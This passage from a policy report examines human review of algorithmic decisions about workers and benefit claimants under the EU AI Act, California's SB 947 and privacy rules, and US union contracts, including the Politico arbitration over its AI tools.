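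Deployers must also tell people, including job applicants and benefit claimants, when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 86 adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

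This right applies even if a person made the final decision using the software's output, so it covers the cases that worried Metikoš after the Uber rulings. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published a more sceptical view that the new right may have little practical effect beyond the GDPR's. The new right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and only to high-risk systems.

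BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from Europe's main consumer federation, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. Article 86 does not give anyone a right to a new decision, so a claimant who learns that the software misread her income still has to use the benefits system's ordinary appeal.

### A benefits office buys a fraud score

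Suppose a benefits office buys software that scores claimants from 0 to 100 on the risk that they have hidden income. A caseworker reviews everyone who scores above 80 and can stop their benefits and reclaim past payments. The office uses the score to decide whether to revoke benefits, so the system is high-risk. The vendor can't rely on the exception for preparatory work, because the software profiles claimants.

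| Task | Who must do it | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Explain what the score means and where it fails | Vendor | Instructions that give error rates and known problems, such as irregular earnings |
| Make overriding possible | Vendor | A working override, and tests with caseworkers |
| Assign suitable reviewers | Office | Training records, written authority to clear claimants, and caseloads |
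| Monitor the system | Office | Fresh decisions on a sample of cases, and reports of faults to the vendor |
| Keep logs | Office | At least six months of system logs, with caseworkers' reasons |
| Assess the effect on people's rights before first use | Office | An assessment that describes the oversight |
| Inform claimants and explain decisions | Office | Letters that state what part the score played |

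The office must also check that the system is in the EU database and register its own use. It may not have to inform the caseworkers under the workplace rule, since the software scores claimants rather than staff. That would change if the office also used the system to measure how quickly the caseworkers worked.

Much of this evidence would show only that the office followed a procedure. A caseworker can attend a course, have authority to override scores and still approve every one. Planting errors among her cases or having someone recheck them blind would show whether she catches mistakes, but the Act sets no minimum share that reviewers must catch.

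The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. Some people in Michigan learned of a fraud finding against them only years later, when the state took their money. The office would be wise to keep its records for as long as a claimant can contest the debt.

### A later start, and unfinished guidance

The oversight duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. National Law Review reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

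Public authorities and their suppliers have until 2 August 2030 to make systems already on the market comply. For private employers, the duties apply to an existing system only if its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that the date the first unit of a model reached the market determines whether a system counts as existing. An employer could therefore apparently avoid the new duties in 2029 by buying a hiring tool that first reached the market in 2027 and has not changed since, though the GDPR would still apply.

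The amendment does not change the start date of Article 86, the right to an explanation, which is in a different chapter from the oversight duties. The right has arguably applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

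The amendment also weakened a separate training duty that has applied since February 2025. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it, but now they must take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. Article 26 will still require training for the people who oversee high-risk systems, but only from the later date.

The Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems in May 2026. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that guidelines on compliance will follow. The amended Act requires the Commission to explain how to apply Articles 14 and 26. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, already has its own guideline on Article 14. Even so, OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026), which a Swedish union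 lawyer wrote in November, says it is not yet clear how to meet the oversight requirement.

A European technical standard on human oversight is also still a draft. The German standards body, DIN, issued its edition as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and public comment on it closed on 7 October. Vendors have a strong interest in the final version, because the law presumes that a system complies if it follows a standard the EU has formally accepted. The benefits office may learn less from it, since DIN describes the draft as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service.

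### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green published *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* in 2021, while the AI Act was still a proposal. He argues that people cannot perform the oversight these policies assign them. They follow an algorithm's bad advice, override its good advice and often can't tell the two apart. A policy that depends on their oversight therefore doesn't protect the public from a bad algorithm.

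Green also thinks such policies do harm. An agency that might have hesitated to buy an inaccurate or biased system can buy it and promise that a person will check the results. He says this creates a false sense of security and gives agencies a loophole for escaping accountability. When the system fails, attention turns to the person who approved the result rather than to the officials who bought the software or the company that sold it.

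In the benefits office, that person is the caseworker, whose name is in the log next to the decision to stop a claimant's benefits. The log may not show that she had sixty other files that day, or that her manager had questioned her last three overrides. An investigator who reads only the log will probably conclude that she was careless.

Green would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm and to provide evidence in advance that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

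Suppose the benefits office tests the fraud score on 1,000 old cases whose correct outcomes it knows. The software alone gets 250 wrong. Caseworkers who see its scores correct 100 of those errors but wrongly overturn 75 of the 750 correct results, which leaves 225 errors, so their review is useful. But if the same caseworkers make only 200 errors without any software, the office should not buy it. The comparison between caseworkers with and without the software matters most to claimants, but Articles 14 and 26 don't require it.

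### How far the critique applies to the Act

Green's claim about human ability is too broad if he means that oversight never works. Allegheny County's staff noticed scores that were far too low, which is a reason to test each office's arrangements rather than assume they will all fail. Green's proposal allows this, since an agency with good evidence could keep its reviewers.

The Act doesn't rely on human reviewers alone. High-risk systems must also meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation and accuracy, and Article 14 presents oversight partly as a way to deal with risks that remain after those measures. These requirements partly address the concern that human oversight legitimises bad software. They would address it better if independent bodies checked compliance, but vendors of most employment and benefits systems assess their own.

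The Act handles blame better than Green's argument might suggest, because it places duties on the vendor and the organisation and none on the caseworker. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, though each country decides whether to fine its public authorities. But these rules don't stop an office from disciplining a caseworker for a mistake made likely by the workload it set. A union would have to seek that protection in a collective agreement or in other law.

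Requiring proof in advance has drawbacks. While an agency runs its tests, people go on making the decisions without software, and the evidence on hiring managers and bail judges shows that their decisions can be worse than a simple score's. A good result can also go out of date as experienced staff leave. These are reasons to keep the trial short and repeat it later, but weak reasons to skip it when the decision is whether to stop somebody's benefits. The delay to December 2027 leaves time to run a trial.

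### A proposed law on algorithmic management

In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor and evaluate work. Parliament wanted people, not software, to decide matters such as hiring, dismissal and changes to pay.

The Commission has taken up the subject in its planned Quality Jobs Act, which would also cover workplace safety and subcontracting. The Brussels Times' *Labour exploitation and AI oversight targeted* reports that 12 trade unions and 22 employer organisations responded to a first consultation. A second, which ran until 28 September 2026, included ideas for making automated decisions more transparent and limiting excessive monitoring. In August, money.ro's *UE pregătește noi reguli pentru piața muncii* (2026) described the use of AI and algorithms to manage staff as one of the most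 important chapters of the future law.

By the end of November the Commission had not published a proposal. Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible, hoped it would publish one in early December, according to Social Europe. The Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on the text, so any new rights are probably years away.

Social Europe argues that the law should guarantee independent human review, which would help a warehouse worker whose manager has a packing target to meet. It also argues that employers should remain responsible for software they buy, and that unions should be able to bargain over the design and introduction of a system. Employers may object that this would slow them down. Social Europe cites an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers improved the quality of their jobs and preserved the productivity gains. Three firms are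 too few to settle the matter, particularly since many German employers are already used to works councils.

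## California's rules on dismissal and discipline by software

California has already passed a law on dismissal and discipline by software, while the EU has yet to propose its law on algorithmic management. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, it will bar employers from relying solely on software to fire or discipline an employee. Separate duties under the state privacy agency's rules begin on 1 January 2027. The two sets of rules have different requirements for human reviewers, and employers benefit more from having a reviewer under the privacy rules.

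### SB 7 and the veto

SB 947 was the state's second attempt, after SB 7, to require a person to review dismissals that software had largely decided. Both bills came from state senator Jerry McNerney. SB 7 went much further, covering contractors as well as employees and requiring employers to notify workers before using software for almost any employment decision, including hiring. Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI* reports that SB 7 passed the Assembly by 45 votes to 17 and the Senate by 28 to 9 in September 2025. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led the opposition, arguing that the bill would make it harder and more expensive for small businesses to use contractors.

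Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025. He agreed that employers could harm workers with unregulated software, but he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for even harmless tools. He also opposed a ban on using customer ratings as the main data for automated decisions, because employers might want to reward highly rated staff. According to *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025), he thought that the privacy agency's rules already covered part of the problem and wanted to see how well they worked before adding a new law. However, he signed SB 947 three months before the duties in those rules were due to begin.

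### What the legislature cut from SB 947

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947, which in California means it backed and campaigned for the bill from outside the legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 23 June, lists teachers, firefighters and school employees among the bill's supporters. CalChamber again led the opponents, who included Uber, Lyft, hospitals and grocers, as well as public employers such as the League of California Cities.

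McNerney had already dropped the advance notices and the restriction on customer ratings. The legislature then removed a good deal more, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show:

| Earlier versions of SB 947 | Final law |
|---|---|
| Workers could sue for damages | No express right for workers to sue |
| Covered contractors and deactivation | Covers only the discipline and dismissal of employees |
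| The reviewer had to carry out an independent investigation | A person must "corroborate" the decision |
| Employers could not base employment decisions on predictions of workers' behaviour | Employers may not predict that workers will use their legal rights and punish them for it |
| Workers could get a copy of 12 months of their data | Workers can get a description of their data |

By mid-June the bill no longer included the right to sue, and the other cuts came after the June hearing. The cuts probably helped the bill pass, though the votes alone don't prove it. The Assembly approved the final version 53 to 14, with eight more votes in favour than SB 7 had received, and the Senate approved it 28 to 10, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The bill became Chapter 859 of the state's 2026 statutes on the day Newsom signed it.

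The cuts matter most to people who work through apps. SB 947 does not protect a contractor who drives for Uber in California if software blocks her account, as happened to the drivers in the Amsterdam cases.

### What SB 947 requires

The law covers private and public employers. It applies to any software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation that informs a human decision or replaces it. Calculators, databases and spam filters are excluded. "Data analytics" could include a fairly simple productivity formula, so the definition seems broader than that in the EU's AI Act. A narrow exemption covers some work on aircraft, defence and national security.

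An employer may not rely solely on such software to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on the software's output, it must have a person corroborate the decision. That person can use manager evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews, which may include online customer reviews, but can also use the data that produced the output. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reported that managers must provide their own evidence, which describes earlier versions of the bill more accurately.

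A reviewer can sometimes find a mistake by checking the data the software used. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a company whose cameras wrongly penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off. A manager who watched the footage could have seen the mistake. The drivers lost bonuses, which may not count as discipline under SB 947. In other cases the reviewer needs a different record. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that reads an employee's timecards and flags chronic absence. Rereading the timecards would only confirm the absences, but his personnel file shows that he was on protected leave.

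If the employer can't corroborate the output, or if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. A manager therefore can't note the reviewer's objection and proceed anyway. But a reviewer who doesn't look for problems won't reach that conclusion, and the law sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't require reviewers to have any training.

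An employer that relied primarily on software to discipline or dismiss an employee must say so in a separate written notice to her when it announces the decision. The notice must confirm that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, name someone to contact and state that the employer may not retaliate. The employee can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of the data the software used about her, but the law gives her no right to appeal.

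The Labor Commissioner, who heads the state's labour standards agency, and public prosecutors can enforce the law. The penalty is $500 per violation, and they can also seek court orders, punitive damages and legal fees. CDF Labor Law (2026), a firm that represents employers, also lists reinstatement as a possible remedy. Once someone shows that an employer used software to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the software or that it followed the law. Uber's drivers had the harder task of first proving that a decision about them was automated.

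### The privacy agency's three-part test

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) wrote its rules under the state's consumer privacy law, which also protects workers and job applicants. The rules apply to businesses that use technology to replace or substantially replace human judgement in a "significant decision". Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* lists these decisions, which include providing or denying jobs, contract work, pay, loans, housing and healthcare.

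Technology substantially replaces human judgement if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker, a law firm, quotes the three things that human involvement requires. The reviewer must:

1. know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision
2. review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

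According to another firm, Kegler Brown, a decision that fails any part of this test counts as made without human involvement. The business must then give people access to information about its use of the technology and a way to opt out of it. It can offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead of the opt-out. National Law Review notes a further exception for some personnel decisions if the technology works as intended and does not discriminate.

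A business that passes the test has none of these duties, because its software no longer counts as automated decisionmaking technology. As in Britain, this gives employers an incentive to review decisions properly, but also to claim that they do when they don't. National Law Review says the reviewers will probably be fairly senior, since they need the authority to change decisions. Senior staff may also have the least time to read files.

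The agency's first draft, CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), was broader. It also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, so a business could have owed duties even where a manager made the final decision. CalChamber (2025) argued that the agency had exceeded its powers and that the opt-out should apply only to significant decisions made without human involvement. After broad criticism, the agency narrowed the definition in May 2025, and its board adopted the rules on 24 July, according to CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025). CalChamber, one of many critics, got much of what it had asked for on this point.

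### Forty dismissals in an hour

In the earlier example, a warehouse manager confirms forty dismissals in an hour. One of the workers scored 61 against a threshold of 65 because he spent two of the three weeks beside a broken conveyor. For this example, the company is subject to both sets of rules and the dismissals take place in August 2027.

Under the privacy rules, the manager may well pass the first and third parts of the test, because he knows what the score means and could have cancelled any of the dismissals. He fails the second part because he didn't analyse the score or look at anything else, so the company owes the worker the rights that come with an automated decision. If the manager had read the equipment log and shift records and weighed them against the score, the company would have owed the worker nothing under these rules, even if the manager had still dismissed him.

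SB 947 is stricter about a manager who only clicks "confirm". If he adds nothing to the score, the company has probably relied solely on software, which the law forbids. The company might argue that he corroborated each score by glancing at the packing counts behind it. That defence is weak if he only clicked, but harder to dismiss if he spent his ninety seconds checking the software's addition. The counts would be accurate, but they would include nothing about the conveyor.

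| | Privacy rules | SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the manager's click count as review? | No | Probably not |
| Could he pass by checking only the packing counts? | No, if other relevant information exists | Perhaps |
| What does the company owe after a proper review? | Nothing under these rules | A notice, if it still relied primarily on the score |
| What can the worker get if the review was inadequate? | Information, and an opt-out or an appeal | A complaint to the Labor Commissioner, and possibly his job back |

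The worker might find the conveyor problem himself if he had his hourly packing counts, because the counts would fall when he moved to that station and recover when he left. The earlier versions of SB 947 would have given him a copy of the data. The final law lets the company describe the data instead, and the description might be little more than his average for the three weeks.

Proper review would be slow but affordable. At 15 minutes each, the forty cases would take ten hours instead of one. If the manager's time costs $60 an hour, the extra nine hours cost $540, or $13.50 per worker. With a $500 penalty for each worker, skipping the review saves the company money only if the chance of a penalty is below about 3%. The chance could easily be that low, because the Labor Commissioner may investigate but does not have to, and a company that claims it didn't rely primarily on the score will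 not send the notice that would have alerted the worker.

### Cost, scope and empty approval

Business groups told the Assembly committee that SB 947 would regulate low-risk software in companies of every size, that any misstep could lead to expensive litigation, and that the bill would discourage the development of tools that can reduce bias. Their objection to its scope was stronger against earlier versions. In February, Fisher Phillips (2026), a firm that advises employers, warned that the definition of covered systems could include software that ranks job applicants. The definition could still include such software, but in the final version the duties of review and notice apply only when an employer uses a covered system to discipline or dismiss an employee.

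Employers have a better case about the word "primarily", which the law does not define. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) predicts that courts will have to settle its meaning. Suppose attendance software flags an employee, and her manager then reads her file, talks to her and dismisses her for reasons that include the absences. The software started the inquiry, but it's unclear whether the company relied primarily on it. An employer can use this uncertainty to avoid sending the notice, though a careful one may send it anyway.

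The unions and their allies argued that an employer should have to corroborate a dismissal independently, because otherwise the software has in effect made the decision. They cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a CV-writing website, in which 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about workers and a fifth of those let it decide without human input. That would be about 12% of all managers, though a company's own survey is weak evidence for the exact figure. The flight-simulator experiments support the argument better, because a manager who sees only a score has less information than the students in those experiments had.

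The same coalition complained that speed quotas had led Amazon warehouse workers to skip bathroom breaks. SB 947 does little about this problem, because a reviewer can accurately confirm that a worker missed a quota even though the quota itself may be unsafe.

### Wording in other states

California's two tests are more specific than most of the American examples Khan describes. A single click might satisfy Virginia's criminal-justice law, and a bill that asks for "meaningful review" leaves a court to decide how much review is enough. Washington's healthcare law is more precise about who must review a decision, and when. According to National Law Review, California's privacy rules are stricter than Colorado's detailed regulations on profiling in some respects and looser in others. An employer that operates in several states therefore can't assume that one review procedure will satisfy them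 all.

### Lobbying as a union method

Most American workers have no union to bargain for them, but a law can cover them. The California federation needed two sessions to get SB 947, and it accepted a much weaker duty for reviewers than the independent investigation it had wanted. It also won related laws in the same session. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) describes one that bans AI surveillance tools from inferring workers' emotions, with an unclear exception for safety, and another that requires employers to disclose when automation causes a mass layoff. Business groups also lobbied with some success in the legislature and at the privacy agency, where changes to definitions get less public attention.

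SB 947 does not apply to workers under a collective agreement that explicitly waives it, sets their pay and working conditions, and provides "protection from algorithmic management". The law doesn't define that protection. A strong union could use the waiver to obtain the independent investigation that the legislature removed, but a weak one might give up the law's protections in return for a vague clause.

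## Union contracts in the United States and Canada

SB 947 does not include an independent investigation, so a Californian union that wants one will have to bargain for it. American labour law can require employers to bargain over many uses of software, but it can't make them agree, and for some decisions it requires bargaining only over the effects. Union members' protections therefore depend mostly on the wording of their contract and on whether the union enforces it.

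### What an employer must bargain over

The National Labor Relations Act covers most private employers in the United States. It requires an employer whose workers have chosen a union to bargain in good faith over wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment. The employer generally can't change any of these until it has given the union a chance to bargain and the talks have reached a genuine deadlock. After that, it may make the change without the union's agreement.

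Employers usually have to bargain with the union over software that monitors or scores workers, because it changes how they judge workers and can lead to discipline. In 1997 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the National Labor Relations Act, decided that Colgate-Palmolive had to bargain over hidden cameras at one of its plants. The same reasoning seems to apply to a productivity score.

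Employers have more freedom over the direction of the business. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company closing part of its operations for economic reasons did not have to bargain over the decision to close, only over its effects on workers. Effects bargaining covers issues such as severance, retraining and the order of layoffs.

Suppose a warehouse buys packing robots and software that scores the remaining packers. The company might argue that buying robots is a business decision, so it only has to negotiate over the effects. It would struggle to make the same argument about the scores, and the union could demand to negotiate what the software counts, where the threshold is set and who reviews a low score. Many AI systems both automate work and evaluate workers, so the two sides can disagree about what the company must negotiate.

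A union can also give up its right to bargain while a contract is in force. The 2024 agreement between the news company Politico and the Washington-Baltimore News Guild lets management set performance metrics and change technologies, and neither side has to bargain during the contract unless the agreement specifically requires it. The National Labor Relations Board has changed its position more than once on how explicit such a waiver must be. Because this wording is so broad, the journalists needed a separate contract article on AI to be sure of a say before the agreement expires in January 2027.

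### A hearing before an outsider

Most American workers without a union are employed "at will", so the employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. Union contracts usually require "just cause" for dismissal. If the union thinks a dismissal lacked just cause, it can take the case through the grievance procedure to an arbitrator, whom the union and the employer choose together.

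Arbitrators have no single definition of just cause, but many draw on questions that the arbitrator Carroll Daugherty set out in the 1960s. These cover whether the worker knew the rule, whether the rule was reasonable, whether the employer investigated fairly before punishing the worker, whether it has proof, whether it treats other workers the same way, and whether the penalty fits the offense. The employer normally has to prove its case.

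The packer who spent two weeks beside a broken conveyor would have a strong case against his dismissal. He may have known about the threshold, and it may be reasonable, but the manager confirmed forty dismissals in an hour without investigating any of them. An arbitrator could order the company to take the packer back and pay his lost wages.

The union would not have to show that software made the decision, because just cause applies in the same way to a dismissal by software, by a manager, or by a manager who merely approved the software's decision. This is an advantage over data protection law and California's rules, under which an employer can escape duties by arguing that a person was sufficiently involved.

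The union can also demand information it needs to pursue a grievance, such as the packer's hourly counts and the equipment log. Confidentiality can limit this right. In 1979, the Supreme Court held that Detroit Edison did not have to give its aptitude test questions directly to the union, and could ask for employees' consent before disclosing their individual scores. A software vendor might similarly argue that its scoring formula is confidential.

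Arbitrators can order employers to reinstate dismissed workers, as they did in a recent case that did not involve software. The Washington Post dismissed the columnist Karen Attiah over social media posts after the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In August 2026 an arbitrator ruled that the newspaper had lacked sufficient cause and ordered it to reinstate her, Williams (2026) reported.

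Attiah waited almost a year. Politico's contract has three steps, and if both sides use every day allowed, it takes 115 working days, or 23 weeks, to choose an arbitrator. The union, not the worker, decides whether to demand arbitration. Employees in their first six months at Politico have no just-cause protection.

Layoffs are another gap. Politico generally has to lay off its newest staff first, which leaves little room for a software ranking. But it may exempt up to 30% of the affected employees for reasons it considers essential, and the guild can't take those choices to arbitration. If managers used a performance score to choose whom to exempt, the contract would provide no outside review of it.

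### Notice, bargaining and committees

AI clauses add rights that apply before anyone is disciplined. The most common of these clauses require the employer to warn the union. Politico must give at least 60 calendar days' notice of new AI that will "materially and substantively impact" union members' duties. Las Vegas hotel workers obtained six months' notice of new technology in their 2018 contracts. ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, agreed with its union in 2023 to give notice when AI might affect members' work, and to bargain over the effects if asked.

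A clause requiring advance notice of major technological changes leaves the employer to judge, at least at first, whether a tool matters enough to mention. The newspaper group McClatchy uses a "content scaling agent", built on Anthropic's Claude, to repackage reporters' stories for particular audiences. *Fighting the Machine* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) reports that unions at the Miami Herald, the Sacramento Bee and other McClatchy papers have filed grievances saying the company broke such clauses. The outcome may depend on whether repackaging a story this way is a major change or just a new way to do an old task.

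Advance notice gives a union time to bargain but does not let it block a change. Once Politico has given notice, it must bargain over the effects if the guild asks. If they have not agreed when the 60 days end, Politico can put its final proposal into practice. The guild has also promised not to strike during the contract, so it has little to bargain with except persuasion and publicity. In April 2026, staff at EdSource, a Californian education news site, were demanding that generative AI tools require the union's approval as well as management's, which would bring them closer to the rights that German law gives works councils.

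Joint committees let unions and employers talk outside formal negotiations. Politico's contract says only that its labour-management committee may discuss the "general topic" of new AI. Hollywood screenwriters can meet the studios at least twice a year under their 2023 contract to discuss the studios' current and planned use of generative AI. A committee that sees results for a whole workforce could notice a faulty threshold that no single grievance would expose, but these committees can't order the employer to change it.

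### Monitoring data and discipline by software

Some clauses restrict what employers may do with the data they collect. Politico may install security cameras, but may not use the images or other information from security surveillance to "assess or evaluate employees' job performance". Before it puts new surveillance equipment in journalists' work areas, it must offer to meet the guild and give its reasons, though it may keep the locations secret.

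The surveillance clause offers limited protection. The same contract allows Politico to inspect work emails and electronic files, and the clause does not clearly stop the company from measuring how many stories somebody submits. A union worried about productivity software would need a clause on productivity data.

The Teamsters' national contract with UPS bars the company from discharging a delivery driver "based solely upon information received from GPS or any successor system", unless the driver was dishonest. If the tracker shows a van parked for 40 minutes, for example, UPS needs other evidence before it can dismiss the driver, perhaps a supervisor's observation or the driver's own account.

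The word "solely" is as unclear in the UPS contract as in California's law, because the contract does not say how much other evidence is enough. The exception for dishonesty is also wide, since a supervisor may suspect that a driver who took a long break lied about it. But a UPS driver can take such a dispute to an arbitrator, who will also apply the just-cause rule, while a Californian worker can only complain to officials who may not act.

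Canadian unions want similar limits. The Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE) bargains for almost 310,000 people in Ontario. It has told its negotiators to seek contract language that keeps people in control of AI systems and ensures no employee is subject to a decision made entirely by AI, according to Global News. CUPE also wants to stop employers from using facial or emotional recognition.

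### Human oversight of what AI produces

Journalists have focused on a different kind of review, in which a person checks the software's work rather than its judgement of a worker. Politico's contract says that any use of AI by the company or its staff to assist in newsgathering must comply with the company's standards of journalistic ethics and "involve human oversight". Nieman Lab reported in 2024 that generative AI content at the publisher Ziff Davis requires the "editorial review of human beings with editing responsibilities". The Ziff Davis wording is more precise about who reviews, but it puts no specific limit on using AI to write headlines or whole articles, provided an editor directs and checks the work.

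Some nurses' union contracts provide that clinical technology must not limit a nurse's independent professional judgement, which protects nurses who depart from a software recommendation. This gives them the authority to override the software, but they also need time to examine each alert, so the clause works best alongside limits on how many patients each nurse looks after.

Bylines affect who is held responsible for a machine's work. Reporters at the Sacramento Bee, who ratified a contract with AI provisions in February 2026, withhold their names from stories that McClatchy's AI tool has repackaged. Those stories carry a label with the editor's name and the words "produced with AI assistance". At the Centre Daily Times, a non-union McClatchy paper in Pennsylvania, similar stories carry the reporter's name and a note about AI. McClatchy's chief of staff for local news has said that the company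 will use reporters' bylines wherever a union contract does not prevent it. A reporter whose name appears on text she did not check can be blamed for the tool's errors, a position Elish calls the "moral crumple zone".

### Limits on replacement

Few of these contracts forbid employers from replacing people with AI. More often, they delay the replacement or make it more expensive. Politico promised not to lay off established staff because of AI for the first 15 months, which ended in April 2025. It must still "seek to" make any AI-related cuts by not replacing people who leave, and must offer retraining where practicable.

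If Politico lays someone off because of AI, it owes ten weeks' pay on top of ordinary severance. A journalist with six years' service would get 22 weeks' pay instead of 12, and would stay on a preferential rehiring list for nine months instead of four. Las Vegas hotel workers' 2023 contracts promised $2,000 for each year of service to people who lose their jobs to technology. These payments help the worker, but they are unlikely to deter an employer that expects to save a salary every year.

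Screenwriters and performers have negotiated limits on how employers use AI. Under the screenwriters' 2023 contract, AI does not count as a writer, and a studio can't require a writer to use it and must disclose any AI-generated material it gives a writer. This makes it harder for a studio to generate a draft with AI and then pay a writer the lower fee for a rewrite. Video game performers struck for almost a year before winning a 2025 agreement that requires their consent to digital replicas of their voices and likenesses.

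### What union members know about their contracts

These examples don't show how common such clauses are. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) reports a survey for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation. In January and February 2025, the polling company YouGov asked 1,634 union members whether their contract required the employer to do any of six things about electronic monitoring or automated tracking.

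Thirty-eight per cent reported at least one such provision and 42% did not know, leaving about 20% who said that their contract had none of the six. If all the definite answers were right, the true share with at least one provision is between 38% and 80%, depending on how many of those who did not know have one in their contract. About half of those who reported a provision had only one or two.

The survey gives a fuller breakdown for the 985 members who remembered when their union last negotiated:

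| What the contract requires of the employer | Share of these members |
|---|---|
| Notify workers before introducing the tools | 20.6% |
| Explain how it will use the data | 16.6% |
| Let workers dispute decisions based on the data | 16.6% |
| Limit what data it collects | 14.6% |
| Give workers access to the data | 13.0% |
| Let workers correct the data | 11.9% |

Of the survey's six options, a right to dispute decisions is the closest to human review, and only about one member in six reported having it. But members with an ordinary just-cause clause can already dispute discipline based on tracking data, and they may not realise that this counts. The survey also did not ask about AI that produces work, so a Politico journalist might truthfully tick "none of the above" despite having one of the best-known AI clauses in the country.

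Members with a tracking provision were more likely to say that they understood the tools and had meaningful input into technology at work. They scored about 0.75 points higher on the five-point question about input after Hertel-Fernandez adjusted for their background, industry and union. He does not claim that the contract caused these differences. An active local union could both win the clause and keep its members informed, and people who feel they have influence may be more likely to believe that their contract protects them.

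Members were about seven percentage points more likely to report a provision if their union had prepared to strike, and the difference was about the same if their union had invited members to bargaining sessions. Surprisingly, 51% of members with contracts from 2021 or earlier reported one, compared with 36% of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. Older clauses on cameras or vehicle tracking may explain part of this, as may faulty memory. The older group was also small, with only 158 people.

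Hertel-Fernandez did not compare the answers with the contracts, or ask whether employers had obeyed the clauses or anyone had used them, so the survey does not show how often a provision leads to a better decision. It is also a practical problem that 42% did not know, because a worker who has never heard of her right to be notified about new systems is unlikely to tell her union when one appears. The breach at Politico was easier to notice because it was on the home page.

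### Politico's two tools

In 2024 Politico launched two AI products without giving the guild notice. Live Summaries published running accounts of the Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate. The Capitol AI Report-Builder let paying subscribers generate policy reports of about 500 words, with headlines and citations to Politico journalists' articles. The guild filed its first grievances that August, and the case went to arbitration.

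The arbitrator ruled for the guild on 26 November 2025. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that Politico had broken the contract in both cases by giving neither notice nor a chance to bargain. The clause covers only AI with a material and substantive effect on job duties, so he evidently thought both tools had such an effect, even though subscribers rather than journalists operated the Report-Builder.

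He also found that human oversight was missing. Politico had posted the summaries prominently on its home page, outside its normal publishing system and with no human editing. The summaries contained factual errors and breaches of Politico's style guide that nobody corrected. Editors also did not review the subscribers' reports, which had "glaring errors" and misinterpreted the journalism they cited.

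The oversight clause applies to newsgathering, which the contract defines to include the "organization" of information. The Report-Builder organised the journalists' own articles, which counts against the argument a company could make that a report for subscribers is a commercial product and not newsgathering. The arbitrator looked for someone who had read the output before readers saw it, rather than for people who had overseen the system as a whole by designing and testing it, though Politico might have argued that such oversight was enough. The arbitrator's test is close to this report's test for meaningful human involvement, though here the person affected is a reader who might be misled.

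His most quoted remark is that AI "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output", by which he meant accuracy and reliability. He limited it to AI "as used in these instances", and a newer model, or the same one with an editor, might do better. The ruling rests on what Politico failed to do, so better software would not necessarily weaken it. The winning side published the extracts and naturally chose the most favourable ones.

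Politico's chief executive and editor-in-chief said they respected the decision, Press Gazette reported. The two sides then negotiated a remedy for months. In May 2026, the company agreed to close the Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

The notice clause alone could not have secured that, because Politico could have given 60 days' notice, bargained without agreeing and relaunched both products. But the duty of human oversight has no time limit. An editor would have had to review every report a subscriber requested and every update during a live debate, which would have removed most of the speed that made the tools attractive. This probably helps explain why Politico gave them up, although the company may also have wanted to end an embarrassing dispute.

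The guild won on both kinds of duty, but readers had been seeing the unedited material since 2024, and the remedy came about 21 months after the first grievance. The notice clause would have been more effective if an arbitrator could have suspended the tool during the case.

### Ontario's hospitals

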